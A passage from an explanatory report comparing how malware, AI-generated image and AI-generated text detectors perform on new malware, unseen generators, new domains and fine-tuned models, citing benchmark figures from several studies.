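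Sandbox traces miss much of this variety. Kaya and colleagues measured the distance between two traces by how well they compress together, with values near 0 for almost identical traces and near 1 for unrelated ones. Traces of the WannaCry ransomware family were on average 0.16 apart within the Chinese sandbox, 0.44 between real computers, and 0.67 between that sandbox and real computers. For programs from the publisher of the Opera web browser, the three distances were 0.05, 0.69 and 0.70.

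A sandbox sometimes records only part of what a harmless program normally does. On users' computers, the launcher for Roblox, a gaming platform, either downloaded game files or started the game. Neither sandbox recorded the game starting, and in one of them the launcher created a log file and stopped, probably because it had no internet access. A detector trained on those traces has no example of the launcher starting the game.

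Recording each program on several computers improves detection, but most of the gain comes from the first few traces. The endpoint-trained detector caught 43% of malware with one trace per program, 49.5% with four and 49.9% with 16. Avllazagaj and colleagues had found a similar pattern for handwritten rules. File names from three computers covered 90% of a program's executions on average, and using more than four traces added little.

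### False clues from the sandbox

Kaya and colleagues cite an estimate that between 40% and 80% of malware uses at least one technique to avoid analysis. Malware that recognises a sandbox and stops early leaves a very short trace, so very short sandbox traces usually belong to malware. The detectors learned to treat short traces as a sign of malware. On real computers, however, short traces were no more likely than others to be malicious.

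The researchers looked for this effect in 30 malware families. They classed nine as probably evasive because their traces were shorter in the sandbox than on real computers. In the sandbox, the detector caught 90% of the evasive families' programs and 83% of the others', so hiding from the sandbox made malware easier to detect there. On real computers, it caught 20% and 23% respectively, but the evasive group had only 49 programs, so the difference amounts to one or two of them. The detector's lower catch rate on real-computer traces with fewer than ten actions, 15% compared with 20% overall, is firmer evidence.

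Software installed in a sandbox can mislead a detector too. In the American sandbox, Spotify appeared in the traces of 3% of programs, all of them malicious. The operator had probably installed it to make the sandbox resemble an American user's computer, and malware that infects other programs then attacked it. On real computers, none of the programs whose traces mentioned Spotify were malicious. The researchers found more than 100 clues of this kind. A detector that relies on them has learned to recognise the sandbox, much as the static classifiers learned to recognise packers.

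### What the remedies recovered

For sandbox-trained detectors, the most effective remedy was to match the mix of malware families in training to the mix on real computers, which raised the detection rate from 16.7% to 20.0%. Giving all of the more than 600 families equal weight lowered it to 15.9%, so a vendor would need to know which families were reaching its customers. The researchers then raised the rate to 21.6% by pairing traces of the same program from the two sandboxes and training the detector to represent both in a similar way, which discourages it from using clues found in only one sandbox.

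For endpoint-trained detectors, they replaced the usual labels of 0 for harmless and 1 for malicious with a scale for disputed programs:

label = the smaller of 1 and (d/20)^0.75

Here d is the number of VirusTotal products that flag the program. If five products flag it, the label is 0.35, which marks the program as suspicious but not certainly malicious. Using these labels together with paired traces from different computers raised the detection rate from 49.5% to 51.8%. The test had only about 400 malicious programs, so this is roughly nine more detections.

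Additional endpoint data would probably help more. In a separate experiment, detectors trained on a quarter, half and all of the endpoint programs caught 35%, 41% and 46% of malware. If every further doubling added five points, reaching 95% would take about ten doublings, or a thousand times as much data. The full training set had about 500 malicious programs, so a vendor would need half a million malicious programs that had slipped past the earlier stages. Kaya and colleagues doubt that more data alone would close the gap, because the hard cases and the variation between computers would remain. A smaller vendor can gain a little by combining both sources. When endpoint traces were very scarce, training on sandbox traces first and then on endpoint traces raised detection rates by three to five points over training on endpoint traces alone.

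The exact percentages may not hold for current products. The traces are from 2018 and from customers of one vendor, and all the programs had already passed that vendor's static checks. The three detectors were research designs, and the researchers did not update them during the test. The researchers also lacked most of the original files, so they could not measure how much malware each stage of the whole chain stopped. The results are too favourable in one respect, because the detectors judged complete traces. A product that waits for ransomware to finish will identify it after it has encrypted the victim's files.

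### Why antivirus products score above 99%

Tests of commercial products give a very different impression. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) tested 20 consumer products against 10,000 malicious files in March 2026. Each product first scanned the files, with and without an internet connection, and the testers then ran any files it had missed. A product passed if it prevented or reversed all of the malware's changes to the computer. On average, online scans detected 96.8% of the files, and the products protected the computer from 99.79%. The lowest protection rate was 99.09%.

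The two sets of results mostly describe different malware. AV-Comparatives counts every file in its collection, the great majority of which a scan can recognise, while Kaya and colleagues count only programs that earlier stages had failed to classify. A scan that detects 96.8% of 10,000 files misses 320. If behavioural detection caught just 49% of those, it would stop 157, and the product's overall score would still be 98.4%.

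The products did better than that, letting through an average of 21 files and so stopping up to 93% of those that the online scans had missed. The age of the malware probably explains much of the difference. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting malware at the beginning of February and tested fully updated products at the beginning of March, so vendors had about a month to study even the newest files. The malware in the 2018 traces was unknown to the vendor when it ran, and for the average malicious program, 67% of recorded executions happened within a day of the first. Products could therefore score highly in March even if the malware had infected many computers on the day it appeared.

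The testers also favoured widespread malware, which vendors are more likely to have seen, and the products could combine behavioural detection with information from the vendor's servers. False alarms are harder to compare, because the products raised between two and 54 each on a collection of harmless files, whereas Kaya's team fixed the rate at 1%. The commercial test is more relevant to someone choosing an antivirus product, but the endpoint study is better evidence of what happens when malware is new enough to get past every other defence.

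### Where harm leaves no trace

Malware written with AI still has to run, so the case for behavioural detection applies equally to it, and some vendors say their products already catch it. The model that wrote the code matters only if it changes what the program does or the order in which it does it. *MalGEN* (2025) tested that possibility with automatically generated malware for Windows and Linux. Behavioural classifiers were 85% to 94% accurate on ordinary test data but scored only 65% to 78% on the generated programs. The generated malware had familiar aims but used unfamiliar sequences and combinations of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. Automatic generation may not be the cause of the drop, since the performance of Kaya's detectors fell far more on malware that people were already using in 2018.

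The argument does not apply to images and text. A computer opens a fabricated photograph the same way it opens a real one. A scam email with no attachment is only text, and the harm comes when the reader believes it and sends money. The bank can record the payment, but the victim made it, and it may look like any other. A jailbreak prompt is a partial exception because it produces an answer, which a company hosting the model can inspect.

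A platform can still record what an account does with an image or message. It can log when someone opened the account, how many strangers the account contacts, and whether dozens of other accounts post the same link within a few minutes. These records do not depend on which model produced the content, so a new generator would not by itself make them outdated. They also come from real use, which avoids the problem of training in a sandbox.

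Other problems from the endpoint study would probably remain. If a platform first removes the obvious spam accounts, those left for closer inspection will be harder to classify than average. A charity appealing for donations after an earthquake may suddenly message thousands of strangers, as a fraudster would. In the endpoint study, Defender's own updates similarly behaved enough like malware to confuse a detector. Someone who sends one convincing fake to one person from an old account leaves almost no behavioural pattern, so the platform has only the image or text to examine.

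## Image detectors tested on unseen generators

A platform that has found no suspicious behaviour can still examine the image itself. Detectors of AI-made images rely largely on traces that the generator left in the pixels, many of them invisible to people. Whether a detector can recognise images from a new generator depends on whether that generator leaves similar traces.

### What an image detector picks up

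Most of the generators in these tests are generative adversarial networks (GANs) or diffusion models. A GAN has one network that makes images and another that tries to tell them from real ones, and the two improve by competing. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until an image is left. Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, do this with a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then turns into pixels.

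Each generator design leaves its own traces in the images. Many generators enlarge a small grid of values into a full-size picture, which creates regular relationships between neighbouring pixels. The decoder of a latent diffusion model adds patterns of its own. *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes* (Qin, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes detectors built to find each of these traces, and others that look for mistakes in the content. Park and Owens (2024) point out in *Community Forensics* that small differences in how a developer resizes or compresses the training images can also strongly affect detection. A detector may therefore miss a generator's images even if it was trained on images from a generator with a similar architecture.

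A new generator with a different decoder may not leave the traces an older detector relies on. Websites and messaging apps also often shrink and compress images, which can erase such traces.

Two older detectors, CNNDetection and SAFE, were trained on images from ProGAN, a GAN released in 2017. Qin and colleagues tested them on Synthbuster, a benchmark with images from nine more recent generators. CNNDetection accepted 96.5% of the real photographs but missed nearly all the fakes, catching 14.4% of images from Adobe's Firefly and 0.1% of those from OpenAI's DALL-E 3. SAFE caught 97% of images from Midjourney 5 but also flagged 84.5% of the real photographs as fake.

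Synthbuster stores every image, real or generated, as a PNG file, which makes it difficult for a detector that has learned to rely on file format. If the real photographs in a training set are JPEGs and the generated images are PNGs, a detector can separate them by format without learning anything about generators, much as the malware classifiers learned to recognise packers.

### Thirty-six generators in order of release

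Researchers have often trained an image detector on one generator and tested it on others, regardless of which came first. In *AI-GenBench*, Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025) instead ordered 36 generators by release date, from CycleGAN in March 2017 to two versions of FLUX.1 in August 2024, and divided them into nine windows of four. They used 4,000 images from each generator for training and 1,000 for testing, and added an equal number of real images from four existing collections.

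They trained a detector on the first window and tested it on the second, then continued its training on the first two windows and tested it on the third, and so on. This gave eight scores on generators the detector had never seen. Before each test, they compressed, blurred, resized and cropped the images to imitate what happens when people share them.

The researchers built the detectors from general image models that other developers had trained on large collections. They either retrained the whole model or trained only a final layer. The table gives the average results on the next window.

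| Starting model | Whole model retrained: AUC | Accuracy | Final layer only: AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (large) | 0.942 | 84.1% | 0.885 | 79.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L (large) | 0.920 | 85.3% | 0.885 | 76.3% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 (small) | 0.818 | 73.4% | 0.777 | 69.9% |

DINOv2 had the highest AUC but still mislabelled about one image in six. It usually scored generated images above real ones, but the threshold that suited the old generators did not always suit the new ones.

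The averages don't show two drops in performance, which Pellegrini and colleagues plot on a graph without listing each window's score. The smaller drop came with four generators from late 2021: VQ-Diffusion, Denoising Diffusion GAN, Glide and Latent Diffusion. The larger one came when detectors trained on generators up to June 2022 were tested on three versions of Stable Diffusion and another diffusion model, DeepFloyd IF. Much of the loss came in sudden drops, as it did with Android malware between 2016 and 2017.

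Both drops coincided with changes in how generators work, but a new architecture cannot fully explain the second. Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, and the detectors had already trained on 4,000 images from the original Latent Diffusion. This early example did not prepare them for later versions of the design. The detectors may have learned too little from it because it was one generator among 28. Stable Diffusion's training data and image processing may also have left different traces.

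The windows also cover very different lengths of time. The four generators of late 2021 appeared within two months, while the window before the one with StyleGAN3 ran from March 2019 to November 2020. The benchmark therefore measures loss per group of new generators, not per year. Its real images all come from four older collections, so it tests detectors on new generators better than on new kinds of photograph.

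### What better training and regular updates add

Some of the loss came from how the researchers had trained the detectors. A follow-up paper, *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues, 2025), kept the same windows and varied the training. With the original settings, the average next-window AUC across four starting models was 0.901. Going through the training images four times instead of once raised it to 0.937. Separately, distorting the training images more realistically, with up to three rounds of JPEG compression, raised it from 0.901 to 0.933.

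With both changes, DINOv2 reached 0.974 in a single run, more than halving its distance from a perfect score without a new kind of detector. But the researchers compared the settings by their scores on this benchmark, and they based the improved distortions on those used in its tests. The gain may be smaller on images that another website has processed differently.

The follow-up also compared ways of updating a detector when new generators appear. Retraining on every image collected so far takes more compute with each window. Training only on the four newest generators takes the least. A compromise called harmonic replay keeps some images from every old generator, but fewer from older ones. The table gives the results for DINOv2.

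| Images used in each update | AUC on past generators | AUC on next window | Average training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images so far | 0.993 | 0.946 | 100% |
| All new images and a shrinking share of old ones | 0.987 | 0.934 | 43% |
| New images only | 0.962 | 0.917 | 23% |

A detector detects images from generators it has trained on very well, even after the distortions, so most of the difficulty comes between a generator's release and the detector's next update. Dropping older generators' images from the training data also made the detector worse on future generators, so old and new generators seem to leave some of the same traces.

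### Training on thousands of models

Open-weight generators make detection harder, but they also supply training data for detectors. Park and Owens wrote software that downloaded 4,763 image generators from Hugging Face, starting with the most popular, and made about 400 images with each. All of them appeared to be latent diffusion models, and many were versions of Stable Diffusion adapted to a particular style or subject. The researchers added 19 hand-picked models of various designs for training, and 11 commercial models and 10 others for testing, for a total of 4,803 models and 2.7 million images.

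A detector trained on this collection might do well just because it had so many images. To isolate the effect of using more generators, Park and Owens fixed the training set at 100,000 images and changed only the number of models that supplied them, from 3 to 3,333. They used only the latent diffusion models from Hugging Face and repeated each test with ten random selections.

Performance on unseen generators rose steadily with the number of models in the training data and began to flatten after about 1,000. Park and Owens give the results as a curve, without a table of scores. With the largest number of models, each supplied only about 30 images on average. The detectors improved most on images from GANs and from diffusion models that work directly on pixels, although they had not trained on either.

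A second experiment compared detectors trained on images from 1,000 randomly chosen models with detectors trained on images from ten of the most downloaded. With the same number of images, the 1,000 models always produced the better detector. Adding more images stopped helping much after about 27,000. This is a reason not to train only on the few generators that account for most downloads. However, the test gave every generator equal weight, and a detector trained on the ten popular models might do better if each generator were weighted by how many people use it.

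A detector trained on images from the 19 hand-picked models did about as well on commercial generators as one trained on more than twice as many images from all 4,763 community models. This suggests that a few models with different designs can be as useful for training as thousands of variations on one design. Training on both sets worked better than training on either alone.

This makes the growing number of open-weight models less alarming for defenders. If most new models are variants of a familiar one, training a detector on a sample of about a thousand may provide most of the benefit of training on all of them. A new design therefore deserves more attention than another thousand adaptations of Stable Diffusion.

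The supply of training models has gaps, though. The automatic process worked only with models compatible with a common software library, and excluded DeepFloyd IF, one of the generators in the window where AI-GenBench's scores fell most. Researchers can generate images with commercial models as customers, but they cannot examine or alter those models, and the companies can change them without notice.

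Park and Owens's best detector correctly labelled 89.2% of images in a test with 21 unseen generators. A detector trained on GenImage, an earlier collection with eight generators, scored 81.8%. The two training sets also differed in ways other than the number of generators, so variety may not explain the whole gap. Park and Owens say that the error rate is still too high for many critical uses and that nobody should use their dataset to train detectors for direct deployment.

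### When more generators make detection harder

Qin and colleagues describe a less encouraging pattern, "benefit then conflict", in which a detector first improves as added generators make its training data more varied, and then gets worse. To find out why, they built datasets of 8,000 real and 8,000 generated images. The generated images came from one, two, four or eight generators, and in a final dataset from thousands.

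Detectors turn each image into a list of numbers, called features, and draw a boundary between real and generated images. Qin and colleagues measured how widely the features of the generated images varied. That variation has two parts:

total variance = average variance within each generator + variance between the generators' averages

Suppose two generators each have a variance of 1 on some feature, with averages of 0 and 4. The first term, the variance within generators, is 1, and the second, the variance between their averages, is 4, so the combined variance is 5. Real images might have a value of 2 on the same feature. A detector could easily separate real images from those of either generator alone, but a single cut-off would not separate them from both.

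In the experiment, the variance of the generated images rose with the number of generators, while that of the real images stayed about the same in the first four datasets. The researchers also calculated the Fisher ratio, which compares the distance between two groups with the spread inside them:

Fisher ratio = (distance between the group averages)² / spread within the groups

The ratio and accuracy both fell as they added generators. Both were higher when they trained the whole detector than when they trained only a classifier on features from a fixed general image model.

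These results are compatible with Park and Owens's curve. Qin and colleagues measured accuracy on validation images, apparently from the same mixture of generators as the training images. Recognising one familiar generator is easier than recognising eight, so a detector's accuracy can fall on familiar generators while it rises on unseen ones. The two teams also started from different designs, and a detector's design greatly affects its performance.

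Qin and colleagues retrained several published detectors on images from about 4,700 generators and tested them on four benchmarks. UniFD, which relies on a fixed general image model, averaged 77% accuracy when trained on ProGAN images alone, but 60% when trained on this much more varied set. Swin Transformer, an ordinary image classifier with no special features for finding fakes, reached 90% with the same training data. The team was retraining its competitors' detectors, and better settings might have raised some of their scores. Even so, a detector built around one kind of trace gains little from training on images from generators that don't leave that trace.

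Their own detector uses a small set of reference patterns, or prototypes. To build them, the researchers take real images and images from ProGAN, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Midjourney, and extract 64 directions in which the features vary most. The detector represents every image as a weighted mixture of these prototypes, which limits how far apart the features can spread. The researchers also adjust the underlying image model during training. The detector averaged 95.5% accuracy on the same four benchmarks.

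It averaged 90.4% across six benchmarks, compared with 86.9% for Park and Owens's detector. But only 29 of the 55 groups of test images came from generators that were completely absent from the training data, so the 90.4% partly reflects performance on familiar generators.

### A generator's age and its family

In *Present and Future Generalization of Synthetic Image Detectors*, Bernabeu-Pérez, Lopez-Cuena and Garcia-Gasulla (2024) found that a generator's age affected whether detectors could recognise its output more than its family did. Family could help predict detection if related generators leave similar traces, but they found that it had only a weak effect. They trained five detectors, each on a different set of generated images and the same source of real photographs, and tested each detector on all five sets. The table gives the percentage of small image patches each detector correctly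 flagged.

| Trained on | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion 1 | Stable Diffusion XL | Midjourney 1–2 | Midjourney 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 98 | 28 | 70 | 51 | 97 |
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 50 | 98 | 68 | 40 | 40 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 51 | 33 | 98 | 59 | 68 |
| Midjourney 1–2 | 31 | 18 | 73 | 99 | 52 |
| Midjourney 5–6 | 92 | 26 | 65 | 63 | 99 |

The detector trained on Midjourney 5 and 6 caught 92% of patches from DALL-E 3, another company's generator from the same period, but only 63% of those from early versions of Midjourney. The one trained on Stable Diffusion XL caught 33% of patches from Stable Diffusion 1. Newer training data seemed to produce detectors that worked on more generators, while the oldest images were often the hardest to recognise for detectors that had not been trained on them. The Android malware detectors, by contrast, did better on old apps than on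 new ones.

The evidence for an effect of age is weaker than it appears in the table. The DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 5–6 images came from two datasets by the same uploader, who may have processed both in the same way. If we exclude their results on each other's images, the detectors trained on these two sets catch an average of 50% and 51% of patches from the other generators. The detector trained on Stable Diffusion 1, which is older, also averages 50%. The weak effect of family is better supported because it does not depend on that pair.

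The source of a dataset affects detection rates, even when the generator is the same. When Bernabeu-Pérez and colleagues tested published detectors on two collections of DALL-E 3 images, the detection rates differed by an average of 28 percentage points. Different people had written the prompts and processed the files for each collection.

They also found that detectors caught an average of 77% of images from open generators and 45% of those from closed ones such as DALL-E, Midjourney and Firefly. One likely reason is that researchers can make as many training images as they like with an open generator. For image detection, at least, releasing a model's weights can help defenders as well as people who want to misuse it.

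### Generators released since December 2024

The newest generator in AI-GenBench dates from August 2024. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on the same images and tested them on 33 generators, including GPT-Image-2, Midjourney 7 and Nano Banana Pro. They compared each generator's output with real photographs from five collections.

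For all five detectors, the researchers also saved versions at intervals during training and kept the one that did best on Chameleon, a set of real and generated images collected from the internet. Chameleon became available in December 2024, so it cannot contain images from the 14 of the 33 generators that were released later. The table gives the average AUC for all 33 generators, for these 14, and for the remaining 19, with the last calculated from the other two.

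| Detector | All 33 | 19 older generators | 14 newest generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOX | 0.961 | 0.981 | 0.934 |
| B-Free | 0.916 | 0.937 | 0.888 |
| DINO-MAC | 0.915 | 0.958 | 0.856 |
| RINE | 0.856 | 0.870 | 0.837 |
| SPAI | 0.822 | 0.820 | 0.825 |

FOX, the researchers' own detector, scored best in every column. DINO-MAC's score fell the most. It scored higher than B-Free on the older generators but lower on the newer ones, so someone who tested only on older images would have chosen the worse of the two for newer images. SPAI's score did not fall, but it started much lower.

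FOX's average AUC was 0.934, but its performance varied widely between generators. Its AUC was 0.999 on FLUX.1 but 0.536, barely better than chance, on FLUX.2 Klein from the same developer. A platform that relied on FOX would have had almost no protection against FLUX.2 Klein, and could not have learned this from the average. On Firefly, FOX's AUC was 0.90, but its accuracy at the standard threshold was only 59%. It ranked Firefly's images fairly well but misclassified too many of them at that threshold.

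FOX did well even though Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had produced 98.4% of the generated images in its training data. Park and Owens's experiments would suggest that this was far too narrow, but FOX started from DINOv3, a newer general image model, and the outside check with Chameleon kept it from adapting too closely to Gemini. Every version of the detector scored about 0.999 on held-out images from the training source, so a developer could not have told them apart by that score alone. On five unfamiliar generators, the version chosen by that score had an AUC of 0.950, while the one chosen with Chameleon reached 0.997.

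Giakoumoglou and colleagues excluded every training generator from the test, so all 33 test generators were unseen, but the test is not strictly time-ordered. The cut-off is based on Chameleon's release date, and some training images come from GPT-Image-1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, after a few of the 14 newest test generators.

### Images collected online

In most of these tests, researchers generated the fakes themselves or took them from collections with a known generator. Fakes posted online come from unknown generators, and users have often edited, cropped and compressed them.

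Bernabeu-Pérez and colleagues collected 99 realistic fakes from Reddit and Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, and 121 real photographs from Flickr and from Reddit communities that ban AI images. Ten volunteers correctly identified 73% of the real photographs and 69% of the fakes. One published detector, FatFormer, correctly identified 97% of the real photographs but only 5% of the fakes. Another, DeFake, caught 85% of the fakes but wrongly flagged 54% of the real photographs.

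The researchers' own detector, SuSy, did about as well as the volunteers, but only after they resized the images. At the original sizes, it wrongly flagged 73% of the real photographs. At the best size they tried, it wrongly flagged 25% of the real photographs and caught 70% of the fakes. They chose that size using test images, so a user who had to choose in advance might get worse results. The percentages are also rough because there were only 220 images.

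Chameleon is much larger, with about 14,900 real and 11,200 generated images. In Qin and colleagues' tests, their prototype detector was 71.0% accurate on Chameleon, compared with 89.4% on Park and Owens's test set. Park and Owens's detector fell less, from 86.8% to 77.5%. A program that called every Chameleon image real would be right 57% of the time, and three older detectors scored between 57.0% and 57.4%.

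*Deepfake-Eval-2024* is a benchmark of images, audio and video that people shared online in 2024. Open-source detectors' AUC was 45% lower for images, 48% lower for audio and 50% lower for video than on older benchmarks. A 45% fall from an AUC of 0.95, for example, would leave 0.52, which is close to guessing. The benchmark's developers also retrained some open-source image detectors on part of the new collection, but the best commercial product, at 82% accuracy, was still well ahead.

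A later study, *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-the-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025), re-examined one of those retrained detectors, which had scored 63%, and found that the same simple approach reached 81% with better training settings. Most of the commercial product's apparent advantage had come from comparing it with a poorly tuned alternative. Such a large correction is a reason for caution about other tests in which researchers retrain a competitor's detector and report that it does badly.

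The correction does not change the 45% fall, which was measured by testing detectors on the new images without retraining. The 81% accuracy comes from a detector trained on other images from the same collection. Together, the results suggest that the 2024 fakes still contained usable traces that the older detectors had not learned. A defender with recent, correctly labelled examples could recover much of the loss using free software, but someone has to collect and label those examples first, and the retrained detector still gets nearly one image in five wrong.

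## Text detectors tested on unseen and fine-tuned models

A text detector has much less information to use than an image detector. A post on X may contain only thirty words, and copying it into another program removes any record of the file it came from. Most text detectors either measure how predictable the words are to a language model or learn the difference between human and machine writing from labelled examples.

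### Predictability and training

A language model writes by repeatedly picking a next token (a word or part of one), usually one to which it gives a high probability. Its text is therefore often more predictable than a person's, both to that model and to others. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × the sum, for t from 1 to T, of log p(t))

Here T is the number of tokens and p(t) is the probability the model assigns to token t given the earlier tokens. If a text has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, its perplexity is 10, the same as if both had a probability of 0.1. The detector flags any text whose perplexity is below a threshold.

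Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, calculated perplexity with the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. On HC3, a collection of answers by people and ChatGPT to the same questions, the median perplexity was 44 for people and 11 for ChatGPT. Ranking the answers by perplexity gave an AUC of 0.910. The AUC was 0.907 on ELI5, a set of Reddit forum questions answered by people and by the open-weight model Mistral 7B.

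Other detectors of this type make more elaborate comparisons. Fast-DetectGPT compares a text's probability with that of other wordings the model could have produced, and Binoculars compares the predictions of two open models. Detectors of this type need few or no labelled examples, but many work best when the model used to score the text also wrote it.

Developers of trained detectors usually start with a small general language model, such as RoBERTa or DeBERTa, and train it further on texts labelled as human or machine. In tests by Baidya and colleagues, RoBERTa had an AUC of 0.999 on HC3 answers held back from training. The researchers had matched the human and ChatGPT answers for length, because ChatGPT's tend to be longer and a detector could have learned length instead of style, much as malware classifiers learned to recognise packers. Asking a chatbot to judge the texts worked less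 well. GPT-4o-mini's best AUC was 0.85 on HC3 and 0.91 on ELI5.

Specialised designs seem to add little to this simple method. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa on four public benchmarks and found that it roughly matched or beat the detectors that other researchers had built or recommended for them. The gap was largest on peer reviews of scientific papers, where RoBERTa caught every review by GPT-4o at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the specialised detector caught 63.5%. The specialised detector had used the training reviews only to set its threshold, so much of RoBERTa's advantage probably came from learning more from the same data.

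### A new model and a new kind of writing

A detector in use will encounter text from new models and in new domains, or kinds of writing. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) measured the effects of new models and new domains separately. They collected 3,000 human texts from each of four domains: scientific abstracts, news articles, product reviews and answers to questions. Seven open-weight models each wrote a counterpart to every text with each of six types of prompt, producing 504,000 texts. The researchers trained a separate detector for every combination of model, domain and prompt type, then tested it on texts that differed from its training data in one of the three at a time.

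Most detectors were nearly 100% accurate on text from the same domain and model as their training data. Accuracy fell most when the domain changed. Detectors trained on abstracts were only 57% accurate on news, where guessing would give 50%, although those trained on reviews or answers did better. Changing the model usually mattered less, but detectors trained on text from Qwen or Solar models did poorly on text from Llama.

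Accuracy also depended on the type of prompt. It fell to between 80% and 89% when only one of the training and test sets came from prompts containing sample texts. Training on such texts did not always help. One detector was 99.9% accurate on news that Llama wrote from a plain prompt, but another, trained and tested on Llama's news from prompts with samples, was only 79% accurate. The number of models in circulation therefore doesn't fully measure how varied machine-written text is, since the same model can write text that is easy or hard to detect depending on the prompt.

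Shen and colleagues measured the effect of each kind of change. They trained RoBERTa on student theses and paper abstracts to distinguish text written by humans, by models, and by both together.

| Test texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Familiar domain and models | 93.7% |
| Familiar domain, new models | 92.7% |
| New domain, familiar models | 72.7% |
| New domain and new models | 67.7% |

Accuracy fell by one percentage point on the new models and by 21 points on the new domain. The new domain was essays for IELTS, an English test taken mainly by people who speak another first language, and these differ greatly from theses. A smaller change of domain would probably reduce accuracy less. The researchers held back models by family, not by release date, so the test does not measure how well the detector would work on a later generation. Further training on a small labelled set from the new domain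 raised accuracy there to 91.5%.

Baidya and colleagues trained detectors on ChatGPT's answers, then tested them on text from five smaller open models: TinyLlama, two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B. The RoBERTa detector's AUC was between 0.976 and 0.993 on the models' answers to HC3 questions. On their answers to ELI5 questions, DeBERTa's AUC was between 0.499 and 0.607, close to guessing, while ELECTRA's was between 0.910 and 0.968.

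The researchers treat the move from HC3 to ELI5 as a change of domain, and say DeBERTa failed because it learned HC3's formal style too closely. But about 69% of HC3's questions come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5, so some of the loss may come from how different people selected and prepared the two collections. In the image tests, detection rates for a single generator also varied by 28 points between collections.

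It is also difficult to predict which new models will most reduce detection performance. Baidya and colleagues found that performance tended to fall more for models whose text was closer to ChatGPT's in DeBERTa's internal representation, although they had expected more distant models to be harder to detect. The two Qwen models were the closest to ChatGPT and caused the largest losses. Only one of the six correlations was statistically significant, so the results are better evidence against using distance to predict detection difficulty than for the claim that closer models are harder to detect.

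Xia and colleagues looked for an explanation in 80 features of grammar and style. Losses on new models were moderately related to changes in how often the texts used the past tense or the word "it". For new domains, no single feature remained significant after they corrected for testing so many features. That makes it difficult to repair a detector by removing one misleading feature.

### Confident false alarms

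An ageing malware detector mostly misses new malware and raises few false alarms, but text detectors can fail in the opposite way, by raising many false alarms. Shen and colleagues used MAGE, a collection that covers ten domains and includes text from 27 models. They trained RoBERTa on nine domains at a time and tested it on the tenth. Its average AUC was 0.934, compared with 0.982 on domains it had trained on. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 58.8% of machine text, down from 80.1%. The share it caught in each unseen domain ranged from 27% on a news collection to 87% on posts from a debating forum.

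The detector gave 60.4% of the human texts from unfamiliar domains at least a 95% probability of being machine-written. Of all its scores, 99.4% were either below 5% or above 95%. About 31% of these extreme scores were wrong, and nearly all the errors were human texts labelled as machine text. A rule that sent only texts with scores between 5% and 95% to a human reviewer would have caught hardly any of the detector's errors.

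The AUC stayed high because most machine texts scored even closer to 100% than the human texts. A high enough threshold would remove most of the false alarms, but a defender needs human texts from the new domain to set it correctly. Training on ten labelled examples of each kind from that domain and combining the result with the original detector raised the detection rate at 1% false positives from 58.8% to 69.0%.

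Adding more collections to the training data was less reliable. Shen and colleagues trained detectors on three of four benchmarks and tested them on the remaining one. When they tested on MAGE, the best AUC was 0.61. On another benchmark, the best detector trained on several collections had an AUC of 0.83, while one trained on a single well-matched collection reached 0.92. Thorat (2026) also warns in *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* that combining datasets does not always help on unfamiliar text and can make a detector more likely to learn shortcuts.

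Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, caution that detectors may wrongly flag some demographic groups, or people with different language skills, more often than others. They also point out that AI can help people write clearly in a language they don't know well, so text correctly identified as machine-written may not involve misuse.

### Posts from fine-tuned models

In that 2025 study, Dawkins and colleagues focused on text from fine-tuned models. They were concerned about astroturfing, in which someone publishes many posts to make a cause look more popular than it is. The posts need not contain anything false, so fact-checking may not expose them.

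The researchers took 11,000 human posts from X on 11 contested topics, including Brexit, abortion and climate change. All were from before March 2022, when little AI-written text was in circulation. GPT-4o summarised the topic and stance of each post, and four models wrote new posts from the summaries. The researchers then fine-tuned all four models on a separate set of human posts and had them write from the same summaries again. The table gives each detector's accuracy before and after fine-tuning. Half of the test posts were written by people, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

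| Generator | Trained RoBERTa | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.0% → 83.8% | 80.0% → 71.1% | 64.5% → 51.7% | 82.2% → 49.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.2% → 80.3% | 69.2% → 72.0% | 73.7% → 56.5% | 91.2% → 49.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.7% → 74.1% | not tested | 68.2% → 51.3% | 97.1% → 49.9% |
| GPT-4o | 99.9% → 71.6% | not tested | 56.9% → 49.9% | 94.5% → 49.4% |

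RoBERTa remained the most accurate detector, but it had been trained on labelled posts from the same model it was tested on. Fast-DetectGPT lost the least accuracy and even improved slightly on Llama 3 8B, but it used the generator's own weights. A defender would have neither advantage against someone who kept a fine-tuned model private. Binoculars and GPTZero, a commercial product, were run as supplied, which is closer to what a platform could do. GPTZero had been the more accurate of these two, but it fell to no better than chance.

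Fast-DetectGPT performed worse when it used a closely related model in place of the generator. On text from one fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, its AUC was 0.796 with that version's weights, 0.689 with the original model's weights, and 0.672 with the weights of another version fine-tuned on fewer posts from the same source.

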